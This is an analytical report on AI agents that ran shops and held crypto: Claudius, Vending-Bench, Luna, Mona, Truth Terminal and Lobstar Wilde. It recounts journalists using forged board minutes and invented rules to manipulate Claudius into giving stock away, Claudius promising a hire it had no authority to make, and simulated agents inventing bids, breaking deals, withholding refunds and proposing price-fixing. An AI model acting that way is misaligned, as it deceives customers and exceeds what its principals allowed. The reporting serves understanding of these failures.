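The sum was small, but the proposed terms didn't cap it if prices rose further. The contract was also illegal under the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law. Another employee pointed this out, and Seymour Cash cancelled the contract.

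In the other promise, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to become its security officer after the employee reported seeing people take items from the fridge without paying. Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, and the rate was well below California's minimum wage. When a colleague pointed this out, Claudius backed down and replied that the appointment would have needed the chief executive's approval anyway.

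The purchase check might not have caught either promise, because neither required Claudius to buy anything at the time. Both ended because a colleague happened to see the conversation and knew enough to object. No money changed hands, so the promises count as commitments beyond the agent's authority rather than losses.

### Three weeks in a newsroom

In November 2025, Anthropic let outsiders try to make the shop fail. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a trial of about three weeks in the newspaper's newsroom. Andon Labs supplied the machine, a cabinet with a refrigerator and a touch screen but no locks or sensors. The journalist Joanna Stern stocked it and recorded its contents. Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, started with $1,000.

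The first version used Sonnet 3.7, and Stern had to approve its purchases. When only a few colleagues were in the Slack channel, it refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions" and rejected requests for cigarettes. Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. One of them, Katherine Long, spent hours sending Claudius more than 140 messages, trying to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Claudius eventually announced a two-hour event at which everything would be free.

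A colleague, Rob Barry, extended the giveaway by telling Claudius that it was breaking a company rule, which he had made up, and had to stop charging. Claudius set every price to zero. Around the same time, it agreed to buy a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", as well as bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then, it was more than $1,000 in the red.

The newspaper returned the PlayStation, which probably explains why its headline puts the loss at only "hundreds of dollars". The newspaper did not publish a final account. "In the red" could also mean that the balance was $1,000 below zero, for a total loss of $2,000, but that would be hard to reconcile with the headline.

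The approval rule did not prevent this, because an approval step protects a budget only if the person approving wants to protect it. Under the rule as Stern describes it, the PlayStation needed her consent, but she was there to see how the experiment would turn out. Claudius could set prices without anyone's approval, and that was how most of the stock left the machine.

After a week, Anthropic switched to the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. Claudius could now place orders of up to $80 without approval, a looser rule than the one Anthropic described for its own offices. The limit applied to each order, so 12 orders of $80 would have spent $960 of a $1,000 balance. It did not apply to goods already in the machine.

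For a while the new version rejected requests for lower prices. Long then produced a forged document stating that the business existed to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the newspaper's staff, along with minutes of an invented board meeting that suspended Seymour Cash's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius warned Seymour Cash that this looked like attempted fraud, and Seymour Cash told it to demand confirmation from a board member. After more discussion, Seymour Cash accepted the board's decision and everything became free again.

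This failure is more worrying than the sale of the cubes. Claudius priced the cubes too low because it had not looked up what they cost, but here both agents had recognised the likely fraud and knew how to check it. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as messages filled its context window. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, added that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions of Claude that customers use. He considered the result a great improvement on what older models would have managed. The trial offers little support for that view, since both versions ended up giving everything away.

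### The simulated shop

Real shops are slow to test and each has different customers, so Andon Labs also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench, which preceded the office shop. In the current version, a model runs an imaginary vending machine for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model has to deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands, and its score is its average final balance across five runs. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that each run starts with $500 and takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

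In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average final balance of $11,182, more than 22 times the starting balance. That is roughly 18% of the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could reach, but no person appears to have played the full year to confirm the estimate.

Opus 5 earned the $11,182 when running a machine alone, as TechFeed explains, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) present it as the outcome of a contest between models. In that contest, Vending-Bench Arena, several models sell in the same place and can email and pay one another. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

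These models made money by behaving in almost the opposite way to the generous Claudius. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with competing agents and ignored complaints from customers who were due refunds. Vending Times reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that the competitors agree on a minimum price and soon sold below it.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 dealt more honestly than its predecessors but earned less. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier misconduct. The score rewards such conduct because it counts only the money in the account at the end of the year. It leaves out the lawsuit a real shop might face for keeping its customers' refunds and fixing prices with its competitors.

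The simulation shows that recent models can keep a business going for a long time without running out of money. It is weaker evidence that they could withstand pressure from customers in a newsroom. TechRepublic cautions that the result does not prove Opus 5 would behave the same way in a live business. A model may also refuse customers more readily when it treats them as fictional.

### A boutique and a café

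By the summer of 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines at AI companies and related businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts their combined sales at more than $14,000, or about $2,000 a machine, but that is revenue, not profit. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson estimated that AI was zero years away from taking over a vending machine operation and two years away from taking over something like Walmart. He has an interest in that conclusion, but his vending machine estimate fits Anthropic's report that loss-making weeks had become rare. He also conceded that an agent that handles a single task very well gets overwhelmed by a hundred requests at once.

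The company's larger shops have done worse. In spring 2026, it opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna that runs on Claude. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and responsibility for the human staff.

After four months, Luna was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on reporting by the New York Times. About a month later, in September, an SFGate reporter found that $60,000 remained, as quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). That would be a loss of only $40,000 from the initial $100,000. The discrepancy may come from confusing the money lost with the money left, or from counting different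 costs.

Like Claudius, Luna was lenient, in this case with its employees. They arrived late 27 times, and it told them not to worry. It approved every request for time off, including some that forced the shop to close for lack of staff. When an employee asked for a small advance on her pay, Luna offered to send it by Venmo, although it had no Venmo account. In August, however, it dismissed a worker for arriving late, leaving their post, and charging snacks to the store's credit card.

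Few of these concessions would account for a loss of $40,000 or more. The rent is a more likely cause. It totals $270,000 over three years, nearly three times Luna's budget. If Luna was paying it, four months would have cost $30,000. SFGate also reported that revenue lagged far behind the cost of running the AI model, and its reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon.

The other business is a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona began work in spring 2026 using Google's Gemini. Mona hires staff, orders supplies and sets prices, while human baristas serve the customers. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, cites an Associated Press report that Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that none of the café's dishes used. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it missed the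 ordering deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed the repeat purchases to the context window, explaining that Mona bought the same things again once an old order had dropped out of it.

*Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reported that by June, a screen in the café showed that 300,000 kronor, about $28,000, had fallen to 18,486. In August, the Israeli news site ynet reported in *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* that the café had spent about $38,000 and taken in $9,000 while Mona ran on Gemini. Andon Labs then moved Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which ordered less.

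Mona seems to have cut the café's food orders too far. Over the summer, it detected that the café was throwing away unsold pastries and stopped ordering fresh food altogether, which left a packaged chocolate ball as the only thing to eat, according to the Vietnamese site Kenh14 in *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026). A barista described office workers and families coming in at lunchtime, finding no food and leaving. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

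| Reported | State of the café's finances | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | $5,700 in sales; over $16,000 of a $21,000 budget gone | Landymore, from the Associated Press |
| June 2026 | 281,514 of 300,000 kronor gone (93.8%) | Nextgov/FCW, from the café's screen |
| August 2026 | About $38,000 spent and $9,000 earned under Gemini | ynet |
| November 2026 | Usually fewer than ten purchases a day; no profit | Tuutti |

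The opening budget differs between the reports, perhaps because the June figure starts from 15 March, about a month before the café opened. The losses for June and August agree fairly well, at around $26,000 and $29,000. Changing the model reduced purchases of goods the café could not sell, but the café then had almost nothing to sell.

Andon Labs bears these losses and treats them as a research cost. Other businesses may soon take the same risk with their own money, because in September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform behind its shops, which gives agents access to email, browsers and bank accounts. Petersson had recently told the New York Times that the boutique proved businesses should not give AI full control.

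### Eager to please, badly equipped or set up to fail

Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's problems came from its training to be helpful. The models made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". After the first phase, Anthropic had also blamed too little scaffolding, the prompts, tools, memory files and procedures that help a model work as an agent.

Eagerness to please explains the discounts and free cubes well, along with Seymour Cash's approvals and Luna's patience with latecomers. It does not explain why Claudius did not order the Irn-Bru, since the customer wanted the drink and was offering more than six times its price. It also does not explain why Claudius kept charging $3.00 for a drink that was free next to its own fridge. Those mistakes look more like poor commercial judgement, and better instructions to look for opportunities might have helped.

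Thin scaffolding better explains the cubes and the rubber gloves, because Claudius was not shown the purchase price and Mona lacked a dependable record of its own orders. Anthropic's results support this, since there were far fewer bad sales when the agent was shown costs and had to follow a procedure. The newsroom trial is harder to blame on scaffolding, because the second version had a newer model and a supervisor and had correctly identified the minutes as forged, yet it still gave in. Better tools gave the agents facts but did not make them stick to a decision when a person kept arguing.

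A sceptic could reply that none of this was a fair test, and that Claudius would probably have lost less money in an ordinary office. Anthropic's employees tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, and the company invited the journalists to do the same. They had hours to spare and could get free snacks at no risk to themselves.

That is a good reason not to treat the newsroom loss as typical, but it doesn't excuse the agent. Shops have always had customers who haggle, lie and forge documents, and an agent that deals with the public will meet people with more to gain than a snack, like the strangers who persuaded trading bots to hand over crypto. Many of the losses also required no trickery. The employee who started the craze for tungsten had only asked for a cube, and Mona ordered its gloves without any customer's involvement.

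The complaint about the setup is stronger for the bigger shops. A person with Luna's lease and stock budget might have lost money too, and so might someone selling soft drinks beside a fridge full of free ones. Andon Labs and Anthropic have not reported giving a human manager the same shop and budget, so the $62,000 or $40,000 missing from the boutique doesn't show how badly Luna performed. The below-cost cubes are easier to judge, because Claudius would have lost money on each one however many customers it had.

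## Who controlled the money in the Truth Terminal memecoin episode?

Truth Terminal's maker, the New Zealand artist and web designer Andy Ayrey, managed its wallets and could stop its posts. The bot never had any spending power of its own, though parts of the press called it the first AI millionaire. Anthropic's shopkeeper, by contrast, had a budget and lost some of it. An anonymous person created the memecoin that made Truth Terminal look rich, and the people who stood to lose money were those who bought the coin after the bot endorsed it.

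### The chatbot and the grant

In March 2024, Ayrey set up Infinite Backrooms, a website where two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talked to each other endlessly, according to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*. The conversations sometimes turned to goatse, an obscene image from the early web, and in one the models invented a religion about it.

Ayrey then trained another model, a version of Meta's Llama, on this material. He puts the training data at perhaps 500 megabytes in CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. According to a 2025 profile in Pirate Wires, he had wanted a copy of himself, but a coding error filled most of the training data with exchanges in which Claude had refused his requests. The resulting bot was crude and attention-seeking, and it kept bringing up goatse. He gave it an X account on 17 June.

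Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, began talking to the bot. Squiffs reports in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* that the bot requested $10,000 to $15,000 for adjustments to the model and another $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security. Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin on 9 July.

Andreessen later called this a "personal $50K no-string-attached unconditional research grant" to the bot and to Ayrey, according to DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge*. He said it was meant to support independent AI research, but Ayrey could spend the money on almost anything, and the grant set no limits that he or the bot could have broken. Protos argues that Andreessen knew he was really giving the money to Ayrey, which fits his naming Ayrey as a recipient alongside the bot.

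The bot had also pitched Andreessen a token of its own, which only people who had interacted enough with the bot would be able to buy. The GOAT coin appeared three months later without that restriction. Andreessen said that he had nothing to do with GOAT and owned none of it. His account is consistent with the known facts. The bot's GOAT tokens were gifts, so his grant did not pay for them.

### Who created the token

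On 10 October 2024, an anonymous user launched Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, on pump.fun, a website where people can quickly create tokens on the Solana blockchain. The name came from the bot, whose posts included a vow to keep writing about Goatseus Maximus until it existed. Ayrey wrote on X that the bot "didn't actually make it" and that someone else had made the token and tagged the bot. He also denied any part in the launch. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) also places the posts first, then the token, then the endorsement.

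The endorsement began "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana" and called the token a funny meme. The Information reports that the bot hyped the coin without any prompting from Ayrey. According to Squiffs, though, traders who had already bought GOAT coaxed the bot into discussing it to draw more attention to their investment.

A different version of the story spread after an X account known for alarming posts about AI wrote on 15 October that Andreessen had sent bitcoin to an AI agent and that the agent had now "spawned" a crypto worth $150 million. Some readers took this to mean that the bot had created the coin. DL News reports that GOAT doubled in value by the end of the day, so some people probably bought it because they wrongly believed this.

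*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) contains a milder form of the error. It describes an agent that was given a wallet containing GOAT and raised its value to over $1 million by promoting it. This omits the crypto traders who sent the tokens and had an obvious interest in what the bot posted next. According to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding*, they coaxed a Solana wallet address out of the bot after the launch and sent it nearly two million GOAT.

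### Who wrote and approved the posts

Ayrey said that Truth Terminal "writes all of its own tweets" and that he did not inject messages into its prompts, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. Blockworks reports that he approved the posts. Both can be true, because he could control what the account published without writing any of it.

A language model can continue the same text in many different ways. Ayrey told CIP that he selects among these continuations, picks out the parts that stand out and steers towards novelty. If the model recommended a token in two of every ten drafts, whoever picks the drafts could publish a recommendation every time or never.

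With GOAT, though, Ayrey may have had few alternatives to promotional posts. When users complained about the promotion, he replied that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling" (promoting coins for gain) and that he would have to rethink how the bot handled mentions. If he was right, traders' messages had filled the model's context window with talk of coins, so every draft came out as an advertisement. He could still have withheld the posts or blocked the messages, and he eventually built a filter that reduced the bot's dealings with crypto accounts. Pirate Wires recounts that the bot once posted about a token because a user had threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. This was a crude prompt injection, in which an outsider's text works as an instruction.

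Ayrey also monitored the account in case he needed to stop a racist post. He said publicly that he had deleted only two posts, both showing the original goatse image. But that count leaves out drafts he never published, and he later mentioned things he doesn't let the bot tweet.

Blockworks guesses in its newsletter that Ayrey nudged the bot towards Andreessen, since hundreds of others were competing for its attention. Nothing else supports this guess.

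On 20 October the bot misspelled "groups", which some of its followers took as better evidence of a hidden author. Ayrey said its spelling got worse the longer it read X, because it began to imitate the posts it saw. This is reasonable, since models do pick up the style of the text they are given, so the typo is little evidence of who wrote the post.

Outsiders could not tell who controlled the money by watching the account, because Ayrey had the password and the wallet key and could have done anything the bot appeared to do. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* calls this the "mechanical turk problem", after the supposed chess machine with a man inside, and describes an attempt to solve it. The developers of a bot called TEE_HEE ran it inside a protected area of a computer chip, where it generated a new password for its X account and a new key for its wallet without the developers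 seeing either. The chip then issued a signed certificate that let outsiders check which code was running.

Even this independence was limited, because the developers could switch off the machine, and after seven days the program gave them back the account credentials. The developers go too far when they conclude that an AI without such a certificate is just "a sophisticated puppet", because Ayrey's inability to prove that he left the bot alone doesn't prove that he wrote its posts.

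### Who held the keys

There is less doubt about the wallets. Ayrey made the one that received Andreessen's bitcoin, although Arkham (2024), a crypto analytics firm, captioned an image as showing the bot "creating a wallet". According to MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, the bot had first given Andreessen an invented address, and Ayrey replaced it with a real one just in time. This secondhand account from an Argentine news site may be embellished. If it is accurate, the error resembles the shopkeeper's invented Venmo account, except that bitcoin sent to an address nobody controls cannot be recovered.

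In October, Ayrey said the bot's wallet "is managed by me", as quoted in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. He promised to transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity and to leave its tokens alone until there was a transparent process for deciding what to do with them. Blockworks reported around the same time that the bot could not yet sign transactions. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* likewise describes the bot as limited to generating text and memes.

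Truth Terminal could therefore ask for money and attract it, but only a person could move it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, argues that even an agent with a working wallet, which can make payments without human approval, is automated but not independent, because its operators can still shut it down.

Ayrey set up the promised entity, a foundation, in January 2025. The foundation was to manage the bot's wallet and intellectual property, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*. It could sign contracts on the bot's behalf with the help of human custodians. Ayrey presented it as a short-term solution and said the ultimate aim was to make Truth Terminal an autonomous entity. The foundation spread responsibility for the money among more people but did not give the bot access to it.

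It is unclear what the foundation has done since. MDZ claims that the bot has earned $66 million and can't spend any of it. In the same article, MDZ says the bot paid Ayrey $1,000 from the Andreessen grant for access to an image generator, so such accounts use the word "spend" loosely. If the payment took place, Ayrey both managed the wallet and received the money.

### Did an AI make itself rich?

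The argument that the bot made money rests on its influence. Its posts attracted Andreessen's attention, supplied the coin's name and story, and gave traders a reason to buy it. Ayrey told CIP that the model had persuaded him to take actions on its behalf. A bot that gets people to give it assets has arguably made money even if someone else holds the keys to the wallet, just as professional fundraisers often don't hold the money they raise.

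People made every decision to move money. Andreessen chose to send the bitcoin, a stranger created GOAT, other strangers gave tokens to the bot, and Ayrey looked after all of it. The strangers who gave tokens also had a reason to do so without any persuasion by the bot. Blockworks compares the bot's wallet to a billboard, because anyone promoting a coin could send some there and expect people who checked the public record to see the coin's name. Within two weeks of the launch, the wallet held over 300 kinds of token, most of them with no real value.

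The evidence suggests that Truth Terminal was a human-run account whose model supplied the text. The evidence is strongest on who held the money, because Ayrey's statements agree with what reporters found the bot could do. It is weaker on the posts, because outsiders can't tell how much he selected. Still, it would be wrong to call the whole episode a human performance, since it's unlikely that anyone would have planned a $1.3 billion coin around this image. The model influenced what people bought, although it did not control the money.

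### What the wallet was worth

Two million GOAT were worth about $780,000 on paper at $0.39 a token, the price shortly after the typo. When GOAT's market value passed $800 million later that month, the same tokens were worth around $1.5 million on paper. They made up only about 0.2% of the supply, so the foundation or Ayrey could probably have sold them for close to that amount if buyers did not panic when they saw Truth Terminal selling.

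Truth Terminal's other holdings were harder to sell. Fans searching the Infinite Backrooms logs found a description of a token called SCOOP, with half to go to its imagined founder. Somebody created the token and sent half to the bot's wallet. That share was worth over $7 million on paper one morning and $4.4 million soon afterwards.

Selling such a holding destroys most of its value. Many crypto exchanges let people trade against a pool that contains a token and some money, with a formula that keeps the two amounts multiplied together constant. Suppose a token has a supply of 1,000,000 and a price of $1. A bot's wallet holds 500,000, worth $500,000 on paper, and the pool contains 100,000 tokens and $100,000. If the wallet sells everything, the pool ends up with 600,000 tokens, and the money left in it is:

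(100,000 × $100,000) ÷ 600,000 ≈ $16,667

The seller receives the other $83,333, about 17% of the paper value, before fees. The price falls to less than 3 cents ($16,667 ÷ 600,000). Everyone else who owns the token loses about 97% on paper.

According to CryptoRank, the bot's portfolio held over 500 tokens with a paper value of $43 million by early 2025, but its managers could not readily sell them without essentially killing the projects. This explains why the foundation's finance committee discussed with Ayrey how to avoid disturbing the market, and why it sold some Fartcoin, another memecoin inspired by the bot's posts, off the exchanges. In an off-exchange sale, the buyer and seller agree a price directly, so the sale does not drain a public pool. Unlike the $43 million paper value, the Fartcoin sale is a realised gain for the wallet.

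### Who lost

In the egg order and the office shop, the person or company using the agent bore the loss. In the Truth Terminal episode, the principal gained, while people who had never instructed the bot bore the risk.

GOAT paid its owners nothing, so traders could take out only the money that other traders had put in, minus fees. Some made fortunes, but traders as a group could not profit. It is unknown how much individual buyers lost in total, because reports tracked the bot's wallet rather than theirs.

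| When | GOAT's market value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At launch, 10 October 2024 | About $4,000 | Squiffs |
| Within days | $19 million | Squiffs |
| 17 October | High of $300 million | DL News |
| 21 October | About $220 million at the low, calculated from the price | The Defiant |
| Soon afterwards | $413 million | The Defiant |
| Later in October | Over $800 million | Blockworks |
| Peak | $1.3 billion | Pirate Wires |

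Buyers' returns depended heavily on how early they bought. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) explains that pump.fun uses a formula that raises the price as cumulative demand grows, so each later buyer gets fewer tokens for the same money. The site also takes a 1% fee. GOAT's market value rose 75,000-fold between the launch and the $300 million high. Someone who bought at that high could still have doubled their money, because the value later passed $600 million. But anyone who bought at the $1.3 billion peak and sold later must have lost money.

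The best documented loss came after the bot misspelled a word, when GOAT fell by nearly 60% to $0.21. A follower who had put in $1,000 just before the fall and sold at the bottom would have got back a little over $400. One who waited for the rebound to $0.39 would have had about $750 on paper. The Defiant puts the fall in market value at more than $150 million, but with roughly a billion tokens in existence, a 60% drop to $0.21 implies about $300 million. Neither figure is the amount that people lost, because most holders did not sell at the bottom. The typo may not have caused the whole fall, as memecoin prices often swing wildly.

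GOAT's ownership looked fairly even for a memecoin. The ten largest holders had about 10.1% of the supply, and Ayrey and the bot together had about 0.3%. This lowered the risk that one insider would crash the price by selling. But these figures are weak reassurance, because one person can control many wallets and the figures don't show what each holder paid.

Ayrey still had a conflict of interest. He owned 1.25 million GOAT, worth about $490,000, while managing an account whose posts moved the price. He disclosed the holding on 21 October, saying that the tokens were gifts, that he had not traded since the hype began, and that trading on his inside knowledge "goes against my integrity", as quoted in IQ.wiki's *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT)*. He had also given some of his tokens to friends and AI researchers, who were free to sell. By the time of his disclosure, eleven days after the launch, GOAT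 had passed $300 million and many buyers had already relied on the account's endorsement.

Some followers lost money to a thief. Pirate Wires reports that a man in Australia hacked Ayrey and was "rugging people", which means getting them to buy a token and then taking their money, and that he gambled away the proceeds in online casinos. The profile does not identify the account he took over, the token he promoted or the sum he made. The victims may have believed they were following Ayrey or his bot, but the model did not decide what the hacker posted, and anyone with the password could have reached the bot's audience.

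## How did Lobstar Wilde give away its whole token holding?

Truth Terminal needed a person to move its money, but Lobstar Wilde could sign transfers itself. On 22 February 2026, two days after Lobstar Wilde launched, a stranger on X asked it for 4 SOL (about $320 in the Solana blockchain's currency). It sent him its entire holding of a memecoin called LOBSTAR, 52,439,283 tokens. According to its maker, Nik Pash, the agent had restarted that day with no memory of owning those tokens and mistook them for a small purchase it had just made. His explanation fits the known facts better than the alternatives, but it leaves unclear why the agent found it plausible that $300 had bought 52 million tokens.

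### What Pash handed over

Pash worked on OpenAI's coding tool Codex and built Lobstar Wilde as a private project. He used OpenClaw, software that lets a language model operate a computer on instructions from a messaging app. According to *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way to classify AI agents, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. OpenClaw was about three months old when Pash trusted it with $50,000.

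Pash had kept the agent away from money and other people for weeks. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash, he says he got bored with a harmless agent. He gave it a wallet containing $50,000 in SOL, an X account, and access to trading protocols so it could buy and sell tokens on its own.

It is less clear what he told the agent to do with the money. In his launch post, as HODL FM (2026) quotes it, he wrote "Told him make no mistakes". Many reports add that he instructed the agent to turn the $50,000 into $1 million. But in the post, which appears in French in Cryptoast's *Un agent IA envoie (in)volontairement plus de 440 000 dollars en cryptomonnaies*, he wrote only that the agent would share its journey to becoming a millionaire. In his retrospective, Pash recalls telling it to be itself and have fun, and doesn't mention the million. The target may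 have been a launch slogan rather than an instruction.

None of these versions includes a limit on transfers. ITC.ua's *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar* quotes Pash advising other developers not to give agents guardrails or tell them what not to do. He recommended focusing on an agent's personality and desires.

Soon after the launch, strangers created the LOBSTAR token, gave the agent about 5% of the supply and directed the token's trading fees to its wallet. The agent could now give away assets worth, on paper, several times Pash's $50,000, although he had not added any money or changed any permissions.

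The agent also developed a habit of giving tokens away. After reading a book by Georges Bataille on squandering excess wealth, it began looking for people begging in its replies on X. It would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send the tokens to one of them and post a mocking remark. Pash found this amusing and let it continue.

### How the agent lost track of its tokens

An OpenClaw agent keeps recent messages in its context window and longer-lasting notes on its identity, tools and past work in files on disk. OpenClaw loads the main files at the start of every session. When a conversation gets too long, OpenClaw prompts the agent to write anything important to disk, then replaces the older messages with a summary, a step called compaction.

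On the morning of 22 February, Pash found that the agent had been idle for more than six hours. The conversation contained a tool call with a name longer than 200 characters, which exceeded the limit set by the model's provider, so the provider rejected every request. Pash tried compacting the conversation, but that also failed because it requires the model to write a summary. He had to start a new session, and the agent never got the prompt to save its notes. He believes a newer version of OpenClaw had already fixed the bug.

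*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) warns that these agents can drift from their task even without an attacker, for example when compaction, which compresses the conversation, leaves out an important constraint. In Lobstar Wilde's case, compaction never ran, and the whole conversation disappeared from the agent's context. Compaction might have preserved the balance.

The new session still had the files describing the agent's personality and tools, but the agent had never written down how many tokens it held. Pash told it to catch up by reading its old conversations. It picked up the habit of buying tokens and giving them to beggars, but did not learn how many it held. Pash then told it to carry on as before.

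A user called treasure David wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. By Pash's account, the agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR, checked its balance, saw 52 million tokens and mistook them all for the new purchase. It sent them to the user at 16:32 UTC, according to ChainCatcher.

The mistake was a missing subtraction. Suppose an agent owns 1,000,000 tokens priced at one cent each and buys $300 worth, or 30,000 tokens. It can work out what it bought from its balances before and after the purchase:

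1,030,000 − 1,000,000 = 30,000

If the agent assumes the first balance was zero without checking it, it concludes that it bought 1,030,000 tokens and gives away $10,300 instead of $300.

Pash writes that knowledge of the holding existed only in the lost conversation. That is true of the agent's own memory, but the blockchain had recorded the balance throughout, and the agent could read it there, as it did after the purchase. Checking the balance before buying would have prevented the mistake. The old transcripts were also still available, since the agent used them to recover its habits.

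### What the tokens were worth

Some reports put the gift at $441,000 and others at $250,000. According to ForkLog (2026), ITC.ua and Cryptoast, the tokens were worth about $250,000 when the agent sent them and around $440,000 after publicity pushed up the price. In a post shortly after the transfer, the agent also wrote of "a quarter million dollars".

However, Godbole (2026), in *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile to X sad story*, reports that the transaction showed a value of $441,788. Blockchain explorers, the websites that display such transfers, often convert tokens at the current price, so this figure may come from viewing the page later. But his price data are also consistent with the higher figure. By the morning of 23 February, LOBSTAR had risen 32% in 24 hours to $0.01099. It must have traded at about $0.0083 a day earlier, some hours before the transfer, when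 the agent's holding would have been worth about $437,000. COIN360 (2026) reports a low of $0.0038 before the rally, so both valuations could have been right at different times on the same day.

| Sum for the 52.4 million tokens | Price per token it implies | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $0.0048 | Paper value at the transfer, according to ForkLog and others |
| $441,788 | $0.0084 | Paper value shown with the transaction, according to Godbole |
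| Almost $550,000 | $0.0105 | Paper value after the rally, according to SolanaFloor |
| About $40,000 | $0.0008 | What the recipient received |

The recipient's $40,000 was about 9% of the higher valuation and 16% of the lower one, but still about 125 times the $320 he had asked for.

He got so little because, as with Truth Terminal's tokens, the trading pool held only a limited amount of money. If the pool contains *D* dollars and the tokens for sale have a paper value of *V*, a seller who sells everything at once receives, before fees:

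*D* × *V* ÷ (*D* + *V*)

This is always less than *D*, however many tokens the seller has. CryptoRank's *Solana AI agent ‘Lobstar’ gives away meme tokens after social media request* puts LOBSTAR's liquidity at only $300,000 when the recipient sold. If half of that was money and half was tokens, as is usual, the lower valuation gives:

$150,000 × $250,000 ÷ ($150,000 + $250,000) = $93,750

The higher valuation gives about $112,000. The recipient got less than half of either amount, and $40,000 would be consistent with a pool holding roughly $45,000. Either the liquidity figure comes from a different time, or other traders were selling at the same time and took some of the money. Either way, he could not have sold the tokens for $441,000 that afternoon.

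Cryptoast reports that he sold only part of the gift. SolanaFloor and ITC.ua, citing blockchain data, and Godbole, citing the explorer SolScan, report that he sold all of it. The blockchain evidence therefore favours a complete sale. If he did keep some tokens, they gained value in the rally and the 9% is too low.

### What came from Pash, the agent and the software

Pash knew about the agent's gifts and allowed them. After the restart he told it to resume giving them, so a $300 gift to treasure David was within its mandate. He had never suggested that it give away the whole holding, but he had not set a spending cap or a confirmation step, so nothing stopped the agent from doing so.

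The agent chose the recipient and decided to buy tokens for him. It then treated its whole balance as the purchase and sent him all of it. The software had also crashed and lost the conversation, which contributed to the mistake.

Pash writes that he lost the money "because of a two-hundred-character limit on a tool name". This puts too much of the blame on the software. The limit forced the agent to restart that morning, but any restart without a note of the balance could have led to the same mistake. Pash calls memory loss between sessions a common challenge with AI agents, and concedes that he made an oversight despite knowing about these risks.

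Lobstar Wilde got its own balance wrong, but it seems to have understood the stranger's request. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an incident entry with AI-generated text, instead attributes the transfer to a misreading of that request.

### Was it a decimal error, a trick or a stunt?

An X user called Branch suggested that the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread a raw number from the software and sent 52,439,283. *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) also describes the transfer as 1,000 times the intended amount. If that error alone caused the transfer, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that 1,000 times the intended gift equaled the agent's entire balance. In Pash's account, the two match because the agent took the number from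 its balance.

A decimal error could still explain what Pash leaves out. At the prices implied by the two valuations, $300 would have bought between about 36,000 and 63,000 tokens. An agent that saw a balance of 52 million should have noticed that this was roughly a thousand times too many, but if it misread the balance as 52,439, the number would have looked about right. ChainCatcher treats the memory loss and the decimal error as two failures that happened together. This is plausible, but the retrospective doesn't include the purchase and transfer logs needed to check it.

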